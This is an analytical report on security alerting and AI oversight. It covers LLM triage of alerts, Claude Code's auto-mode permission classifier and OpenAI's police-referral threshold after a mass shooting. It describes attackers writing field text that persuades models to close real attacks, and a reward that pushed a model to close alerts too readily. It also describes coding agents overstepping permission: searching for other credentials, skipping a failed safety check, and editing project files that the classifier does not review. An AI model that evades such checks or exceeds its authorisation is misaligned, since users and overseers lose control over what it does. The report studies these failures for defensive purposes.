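| Method | False positives a day | Attacks found | Found within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (one event at a time) | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
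| Signals added up | 399 | 61% | 2% |
| Noisy-OR, mild rarity discount | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, strong rarity discount | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules alone | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Strong discount over tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with risk spread to linked entities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Signatures find the most attacks but are useless to a team that can tolerate only ten false alarms a day. Adding up the signals hardly helps, probably because the total has no upper limit and a busy entity can reach a high one from trivial signals alone.

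The choice of discount makes a larger difference than the noisy-OR itself. The mild discount divides a score by 1 + log(1 + f), and the strong one uses the formula given earlier. If the logarithm is natural, the mild discount reduces a 0.9 signal from a rule that fires 1,000 times a day to 0.11, and the strong one reduces it to less than 0.01. For a rule that fires once a day, the strong discount reduces the signal less, to 0.82 instead of 0.53. The strong discount separates rare signals from common ones more sharply, and false positives fall by nine-tenths with no loss of recall.

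The independence of the signals matters too. Canale also tried the mild discount with a stricter test of corroboration that required signals from different detectors, not just different rules. False positives fell from 290 to 78 a day, and recall fell only from 62% to 58%. Rules within one detector often react to the same event, just as Microsoft's two sources can react to the same prompt.

The fairest comparison is with the tuned rules alone, since competent teams already write exceptions. Combining signals raises recall within the budget from 52% with tuned rules to 63%, a useful gain but much smaller than the gain over raw signatures. These figures also come from thresholds chosen for each method using the correct answers. When Canale set the thresholds on three runs and tested them on the other seven, the combined score kept 61% recall at 9.4 false positives a day. Tuned rules fell to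 43% recall but produced only 0.4 false positives a day, so a small team might well prefer them. Their results changed this much because many of their alerts have the same score, and a threshold must keep or drop them all together.

Measuring an analyst's work in case files can reverse the ranking of the combined score and tuned rules. An attack on several entities opens several files, and the combined score produces 2.2 files per detected attack, compared with 1.2 for tuned rules. A team that reads the ten highest-scored files a day finds 21% of attacks with the combined score and 25% with tuned rules.

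Spreading risk to linked entities produces a clearer gain. The software records which people, devices, programs and datasets occur together in events, and each signal passes 40% of its weight to its entity's neighbours. Entities with more than 150 neighbours don't pass risk on, since a popular dataset would otherwise connect everyone. Suppose an engineer has a signal of weight 0.5, and two programs the engineer touched each have one of weight 0.6. None of the three alone reaches the 0.7 needed for an alert. With the links, each program passes 0.24 to the engineer, whose risk becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.71, enough to raise an alert.

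Links should matter most when an attack leaves traces in several layers of the system, such as the access records and then a running program. Canale tested this by removing the links and keeping the same attacks and signals. Within the budget, recall was 62% without links and 81% with them on the 121 multi-layer attacks, compared with 63% and 66% on the 238 single-layer attacks. This is the study's strongest evidence that combinations are worth looking for, because only the links changed.

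Canale also planted groups of three faint events on one person or service, a few hours apart. Signatures caught 25% of the groups, while the strong discount over untuned rules caught 70% at 30 false positives a day.

### Attacks that the score misses

Some thefts leave only one kind of trace. If a service copies whole tables out of a database, for example, the only evidence may be an unusual number of rows read in one log. No method that worked within the budget found any of the three types of exfiltration that leave a single trace. The immediate cause was that no detector measured volume in those logs. Canale added one that compared each volume with the usual figure for the same hour of day, and the pipeline then found 29 of 39 cases with no extra false positives. The hour matters because nightly backups move about 30 times as much data between sites as daytime traffic does. The hourly version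 found 7 of 14 suspicious bulk transfers between sites, while a version that ignored the hour found only 2. Canale wrote these detectors after seeing the gap, so although the results show that it can be closed, they don't show that a team would have closed it in time.

In the same experiment, the combination gate caused the pipeline to miss four thefts that the hourly detector had flagged. Used alone, the detector flagged 11 of the 14 transfers, but only 7 produced an alert inside the pipeline. The other four were moderate spikes with no second signal to support them.

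Rarity weighting misses attacks that resemble common events. It reduces detection of the unauthorised checkpoint loads, the study's clearest case of model theft, to 33%, presumably because similar signals are frequent in a company that trains models. The weighting can also fail suddenly when ordinary activity changes. In a test of attacks that used new malicious programs, recall was 70% when the company installed no other new software. With 300 harmless new programs a day, "never seen before" became a common signal, and recall fell to 5%. An attacker who could trigger a rule many times on unimportant accounts might deliberately cause a similar drop.

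Growth causes a related problem. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32% for the version that sends severe signals straight to analysts and combines the rest. Canale attributes the fall to each attack having to outrank ten times as much noise. The formula probably contributes too, because it measures a rule's firings against ten a day whatever the size of the company. A rule that fires five times a day among 200 people would fire about 50 times among 2,000, reducing the weight of a 0.9 signal from 0.6 to 0.15. Dividing a rule's firings by the number of entities before applying the discount might help, but Canale doesn't report testing this.

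The largest loss was on unfamiliar attacks. Canale fixed the rules and their exceptions when only 16 of the 26 attack types existed, then added the other ten. On three two-day runs, the recommended pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the new types (17%). Some of the new types were harder to find, including three exfiltration types that no detector covered. Excluding those 27 attacks, the pipeline still found only 14 of 54 (26%). A team that tests a combination gate on attack types it already knows will greatly overestimate its recall on new ones.

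The results on real logs were even worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) has published 58 days of sign-in records from its network, about a billion events, with the actions of a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) marked. The combined score raised three alerts a day on these records and found none of the 169 red-team cases. After Canale added a neural network that scored unusual connections, the system raised one correct alert, with evidence covering 19 cases, but it also produced 7.5 false positives a day. The data contain only one kind of log and no tables that link devices to people, so there was almost nothing to combine. The signal for a first-time sign-in to a machine didn't help either, because it occurred 32,000 times a day and the discount reduced each occurrence to nearly nothing.

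The study therefore supports combination gates for organisations that have many connected logs. A company that keeps only its chatbot's prompts and sign-in records is closer to the Los Alamos case.

### Language models as a second gate

An alert that passes the risk score threshold can still be false, and several vendors now use language models to check such alerts before an analyst sees them. Canale sent each such alert to a Google model, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the person or service, such as their role and usual hours. If the model classified the alert as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

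In one two-day run, the risk score found 39 of 73 attacks, with 32.7 false positives a day. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and fast model, cut the false positives to 2.7 a day but left 17 of the 39 attacks (44%) without any alert. The larger Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3 a day and lost 12 attacks (31%). Gemini 4 raised the precision of the alerts from 57% to 88%, multiplying the odds that an alert was a real attack by about six. That gain does not justify losing nearly a third of the detected attacks, and a security team could easily miss the loss because it would see only a shorter, more accurate queue.

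Canale recommends a pipeline that limits which alerts the model can close. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model can close any other alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three two-day runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the other 25 attacks. On three further runs, which Canale generated after fixing the design, it dismissed four attacks, and overall recall was 57%.

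According to the paper's abstract, the fixed policy made the model usable, but experiments that removed one part at a time suggest that the policy did less than this. With no policy and no confidence limit, Gemini 4 missed only four of the 127 attacks. The larger change was in the alerts it received. The recommended pipeline spreads risk to linked entities, so one attack usually raises several alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. This protection depends on analysts receiving duplicate alerts. If a team merged related alerts into one incident to save time and asked the model for a single verdict, one mistake could dismiss the whole attack.

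The limits matter more when attackers write text to influence the model. Plausible excuses worked better than crude instructions hidden in log fields, such as "ignore previous instructions", which almost never worked. Canale had a second model invent text for fields that an attacker controls, such as a program's name or the stated reason for emergency access, and revise it after each verdict. The successful texts mentioned repair tickets, health checks or approval from the engineering team. Within eight attempts, they got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept, or 30% when the system required confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk below 0.9. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the attacks it had kept, after up to four attempts. The attacker erased none of seven attacks when tested against the complete recommended pipeline, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

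Canale also trained a small open model on labelled alerts, and the reward may have made it too willing to close them. Apart from a component for citing evidence, the reward gave 1 point for closing a false alert, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false alert to review. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4. A security team would want a far lower threshold. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it hadn't seen before this reinforcement training, and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 had mixed results, so the reward is a plausible but not established explanation. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples, without the reward,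 reduced wrong closures to 13%.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) also found that models dismiss many real attacks. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, gives a model one alert and makes it search the surrounding logs for evidence itself. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. It dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five ways of organising its reasoning was used.

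The model often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. With a method that searches step by step, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did. Asking it to check its own answers made its decisions worse. One checking method corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier methods did. With the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Since 18% of the alerts were attacks, these figures imply that it escalated about 1% of the harmless ones. If one alert in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would mean that only about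 8% of the escalated alerts were attacks.

The benchmark may also be easier than it looks. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. In addition, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule fired on a harmless event in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing all others would catch 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives, without using a language model.

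## Trust boundaries: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the developer for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a preview for Team plan customers and has since made it the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

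Canale's pipeline reviewed alerts after the event and usually needed several signals. Auto mode decides whether to allow an action before it runs, so it can block even the first one. Most actions inside the developer's project go ahead, but those that reach outside it must pass a check.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) attributes the change to "approval fatigue". Users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic believed that many had stopped paying attention to what they were approving. By August, the approval rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

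A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison between plans and actions is also weak evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and only 3% of individual actions, but people often reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different approach.

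Users' settings are better evidence. By August, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For many developers, then, the realistic alternative to automatic checks was working without any.

### The order of checks

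Auto mode applies a user's own rules first. A developer or an administrator can forbid a command or require a prompt before it runs. Auto mode also keeps narrow permissions, such as one for running a project's tests. It suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip the review.

Auto mode doesn't check tools that only read, such as file searches, or edits to files inside the project. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and undo these edits later because they keep their code under version control, which stores earlier versions.

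Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a language model with written instructions. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. The classifier judges whether the action would destroy something, reach outside the user's environment or go beyond what the user asked for. Some of its more than twenty default rules correspond to incidents inside Anthropic. In one, an agent got a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a safety check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check.

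The user's consent can override most of these rules, but only if it is specific. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of force-pushing, which overwrites a shared repository's history. Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises it, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Consent can't override the rule against sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

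The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. This is sensible because Canale found that plausible excuses persuaded models to close alerts about real attacks. Removing the tool results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the actions, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

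The classifier can't trace where the agent got a piece of information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

### Drawing and widening the boundary

By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and that repository's remotes, the online copies that normally receive its changes. It doesn't trust a remote the agent adds during the session. Otherwise, an agent acting on an attacker's instructions could register the attacker's server as a remote and send the code there as a routine update.

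This boundary is too narrow for many companies. A developer may work across several repositories and save files to shared cloud storage, which the classifier treats as outside the boundary. The user or an administrator can widen the boundary by describing the company's systems in ordinary sentences, for example by stating that every repository under a certain GitHub account belongs to the company. Anthropic advises starting with the company's code-hosting account and main internal services, because pushes to a company's own repositories are among the actions most often blocked by mistake. The classifier ignores descriptions in the project's settings files, since a downloaded project's settings could list an attacker's server as trusted.

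Widening the trust boundary can also remove protection by accident. If an administrator writes a new list of absolute prohibitions and leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults, the built-in rule against sending data out disappears. Developers can also add personal exceptions that override some of the company's rules, so a company has to set any firm prohibition in the permission system that runs before the classifier.

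A trusted account may contain both private and public repositories, so trusting the whole account could allow an agent to publish private code. In August, Anthropic added a check on whether the destination of a push or a pull request (a proposal to merge code) is public, private or trusted. The check can miss a public repository because, according to the later documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or the conversation indicates otherwise. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, instead of leaving the review to the server, the classifier doesn't receive command output. If the agent ran a command showing that a repository is public, the classifier could therefore still treat it as private.

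The default rules have also become looser about pushes straight to a project's main branch. In March, they treated such a push as bypassing review. The rules in the later documentation allow it within the current repository, although the classifier still checks it for secrets and overwritten history. A team that wants a person to approve each push can add a rule for commands that begin with "git push", but this misses pushes the agent writes differently, such as with an option between the two words. The documentation therefore recommends a script that inspects the whole command.

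### What the second stage buys and costs

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material at more length and makes the final decision. In March, Anthropic published results for each stage on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
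|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they probably leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

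The published 17% miss rate represents nine misses out of 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be nearly double the published figure or about half of it. The first-stage figure of 6.6% can't be a single count out of 52, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs. Either way, the two stages differ by only five or six actions. The confidence interval for synthetic leaks is much narrower, at roughly 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those attempts for the test, and they may not resemble real ones.

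To work out the precision, suppose that 100,000 actions reach the classifier and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That rate is an assumption.

| | Dangerous actions blocked, of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | about 8,490 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | about 400 | 17% |

The second stage multiplies the odds that a blocked action is dangerous by about 19, but five out of six blocks are still false positives. If one in 10,000 actions were dangerous, only 2% of blocks after both stages would be correct.

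At 17% precision, a security analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert would work for about an hour to find each real case. Auto mode avoids this work by sending each block back to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A false block usually leads to only one retry, so a gate that sends its blocks to an agent can be less precise than one that sends alerts to a person.

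The value of the second stage depends on how much harm a missed action does. In the example, the second stage lets through about 10 dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked, and prevents about 8,090 false blocks, or roughly 780 for each dangerous action. Deleting a production database does far more harm than 780 retries, so using only the first stage looks better on this arithmetic. But developers would then face a false block on every twelfth action, and many have already shown that they will switch off a check that annoys them, after which it catches nothing. Anthropic's choice is therefore reasonable for ordinary coding, but not for a session that can reach production systems.

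In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects.

### Three blocks in a row

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code hands control back to the user. When it runs as an automated job with no user present, it stops instead. This repetition limit supplements the trust-boundary check and is the main way auto mode brings in a person without the agent choosing to ask.

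The two-stage design makes this counter usable by lowering the false-block rate to 0.4%. At that rate, false blocks would reach twenty after about 5,000 checked actions, compared with about 235 using the first stage alone.

The counter includes only blocked actions, so it misses harmful actions that the classifier allows. Suppose an agent keeps trying versions of the same dangerous action and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. The chance that one gets through before the third block is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Independence is doubtful because the classifier may well treat similar commands alike, and the agent has instructions not to work around a block. But the counter only limits how long an agent can keep trying, and gives no protection if the first attempt succeeds. Harm can also come from a chain of steps that each look acceptable, and such chains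 have got past checks that judge one action at a time.

As with Bedrock's filters, a company's security team may not learn about blocks. Claude Code lists recent ones for the developer, but the company needs to set up a script to record them in its own logs.

### Comparing the classifier with people

In August, Anthropic published a study of how well people do the job that the classifier took over. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and gave them a coding task. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

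Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. This drop is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the overall approval rate.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone, so a distracted person adds little as a backup.

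The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Developers working on their own projects may be more careful, though probably not by enough to close a 75-point gap. The study also provides little evidence about developers who deliberately review a few high-risk commands. Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

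The company's data from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works as well as auto mode.

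Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

Anthropic also commissioned tests from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. When Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to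 7%. The result on unseen attacks matters more because it suggests that the changes weren't just patches for known examples.

In a second outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode itself helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wanted more independent confirmation and suggested a malicious third-party software package as one attack to consider.

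### Independent tests

The results above, including those from outside testers Anthropic hired, all come from Anthropic's own publications. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently in April and found a miss rate of 81%.

The test used 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests made the goal clear but often left the exact targets vague, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each test environment contained similar items that the agent was not allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of them to items outside the request. Auto mode blocked 27 of those 142 and allowed 115.

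Auto mode never checks edits inside the project, which was part of the problem. The environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list instead. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits of this kind, and 51 of those were unauthorised. Anthropic argues that developers can undo edits later, but that doesn't help if another system has already acted on the file.

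The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Some of the false blocks are repeats, because the agent retried restarts that the classifier had stopped. But the result makes sense, because the commands for cancelling a user's own job and a colleague's job can look nearly identical, and the information that distinguishes them is often in the tool results, which Anthropic removes from the classifier's input.

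Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17% figure. Their stress test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. The share of actions that skipped the classifier also depends on their decision to keep the lists in project files and on the missing commands. They tested one model, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. A model judged which actions were unauthorised, though a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The study is best read as a warning about one kind of work. A team whose agents manage shared jobs or cloud storage shouldn't expect a miss rate anywhere near as low as 17%.

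Another weakness, examined in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. If the definition was already in the project, the classifier has no way to read it. In 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. In a more varied set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These comparisons are rough because the classifier and the agent ran on other companies' models, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent.

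The same researchers propose running each command first in an isolated copy of the project, listing what it changed and then deciding whether to keep the result. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this check, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the more varied tasks. The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about the check, and a harmful program could run harmlessly in the isolated copy and cause damage later. The method also can't undo anything that leaves the copy, so Wu and colleagues cut off the copy's network access and recorded only the attempts to connect.

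## Serious consequences: OpenAI's rule for calling the police

Before a command runs, Claude Code's classifier assesses what damage the command might do. A chatbot company sometimes has to judge whether a user who writes about killing people will do it. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, when it banned a ChatGPT user for discussing gun violence and chose not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself.

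### What OpenAI saw and decided

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

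OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to alert the Canadian police. About a dozen employees discussed it, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. British Columbia has since sued the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint makes the stronger claim that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, which OpenAI's leaders refused. No reporting so far shows that a court has tested that claim.

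OpenAI has worded its threshold in more than one way. In an early statement to a Canadian radio station, reported by SeekYourSounds, the company said it required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter explains the decision by referring to planning instead of risk. Planning is a narrower test, because someone can be dangerous for months before making a plan.

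Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) gives the fullest description of the conversations. It reports that Van Rootselaar used her first ChatGPT account to discuss a mass shooting at a shopping mall. She later told ChatGPT that she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed that the scenario wasn't real. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine doesn't disclose its sources. If the magazine's report is right, the reviewers had a target, a weapon type and a named attacker, but no date.

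The attack probably wasn't imminent in June 2025. US prosecutors charged an American man with conspiracy in October 2026. They allege that Van Rootselaar discussed preparations with him from November 2025 and raised the idea of attacking her old school in January 2026. OpenAI's leaders may therefore have applied their threshold correctly, but that threshold excluded someone who was eight months away from an attack.

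After the ban, she opened a second account, and Mother Jones reports that she used it for eight months to discuss guns, explosives and mass killing. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary says that the company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. A banned user who resumes the same subject is much more worrying than a new user who raises it once, but counting by account misses the difference when the accounts aren't linked, as happened here.

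### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months before her letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the revised criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

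OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the current process. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations or accounts. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, and can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or act against the account. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

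That wording is almost the same as before, yet OpenAI says it would now make the opposite decision about the same account. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the published threshold about which cases the company refers to the police.

If OpenAI revised its criteria before February, as "several months" suggests, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary mentions no such review. Any team that lowers its threshold should apply the new rule to its closed cases, starting with the most serious, because people it didn't report under the old rule may still be dangerous.

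### Lawsuits and inquiries

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and expressed "disappointment" (CFJC Today, *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, 2026). By the next day they were threatening to legislate (Osman, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*, 2026). In March the government introduced Bill C-22, which would make it easier for police to obtain the names behind online accounts. That would help officers who already have a suspect, but police had no reason to ask OpenAI about the B.C. shooter before the attack.

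Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California, and witnesses to the shooting added 30 more in September, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. OpenAI denies the allegations. British Columbia sued on 21 September, accusing OpenAI and Altman of negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports the province's argument that one phone call could have prevented the attack. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share a Canadian user's data with the authorities to protect the public, but didn't require it to. Much of the negligence claim therefore depends on whether the company had a duty to share the data.

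Several official inquiries are also under way. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reported in July that the police investigation was continuing and that a coroner's inquest would follow. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that on 19 November, after an election defeat, the province's outgoing attorney general asked the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing Ottawa to change the Criminal Code.

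### The case for a high threshold

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them mention violence when they write crime novels, ask about the news or vent their anger at an employer. The base-rate problem applies here too, because so few of these users will attack anyone that even a careful reviewer will mostly flag harmless people.

A mistaken referral can also do serious harm. In June 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore during a wellness check that her boyfriend had requested. Officers who expect to meet a potential mass killer will probably arrive more heavily armed than officers on a wellness check.

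Calling the police also raises privacy concerns. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian advocacy group, opposes new state powers over AI after Tumbler Ridge and describes chatbots as a private place to test ideas and explore doubts. If users learn that a dark conversation may lead to a police visit, some who need help will stop talking, and some who are dangerous will switch to a model that nobody monitors.

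OpenAI's threshold also resembles existing law. The US Stored Communications Act generally restricts what online services can disclose, but it lets them give the contents of messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Other AI developers use similar wording across their services. Google's policy allows disclosure if the company reasonably believes that it can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules on violent content refer to a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither company's wording requires the harm to be imminent, so as written, both could act earlier than OpenAI.

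Most of these arguments support asking for good evidence, but they don't explain why the evidence has to show that an attack is close. That requirement makes sense for someone who can keep watching, because waiting may reveal more and there will still be time to act. But OpenAI banned the account, so it could no longer see what the user was doing until she returned unrecognised. A company that decides a case is too early for the police needs some way to notice when that changes.

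### Weighing probability against harm

An expected-cost rule compares what a referral costs with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack if nobody intervenes, *L* the harm the attack would do, *q* the chance that a referral would prevent it, and *C* the cost of the referral. The company should refer when

p × q × L > C, or p > C / (q × L)

The avoidable harm is *q* × *L*. If it is 1,000 times the harm a referral causes, a 0.1% probability of an attack is enough to justify a referral. At exactly that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 people referred would never have attacked anyone, but the referrals would prevent as much harm as they caused.

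Requiring imminence works differently because it means requiring a high probability no matter how many people might die. OpenAI gives no number, but suppose "credible and imminent" means at least a 50% chance of an attack. Under the expected-cost rule, that threshold would be right only if one referral were half as bad as the harm it could prevent, which is very hard to defend when that harm is a school shooting.

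Rough numbers show how low the threshold might be. US government agencies value a life saved at around $10 million when they assess regulations, so eight deaths come to $80 million, before counting the injured or the cost of a new school. The table shows how likely an attack must be for a referral to be worthwhile.

| Chance that a referral prevents the attack | Referral costs $1,000 | Referral costs $6,000 | Referral costs $100,000 |
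|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 80 |
| 1% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 8 |

The middle figure of $6,000 could be $5,000 for police time and an innocent person's distress, plus $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance that the visit ends in that person's death. All these inputs are guesses, and the thresholds vary by a factor of 5,000. But even the highest threshold in the table is only a 12.5% chance of an attack, so the case against requiring near-certainty doesn't depend on getting the inputs right.

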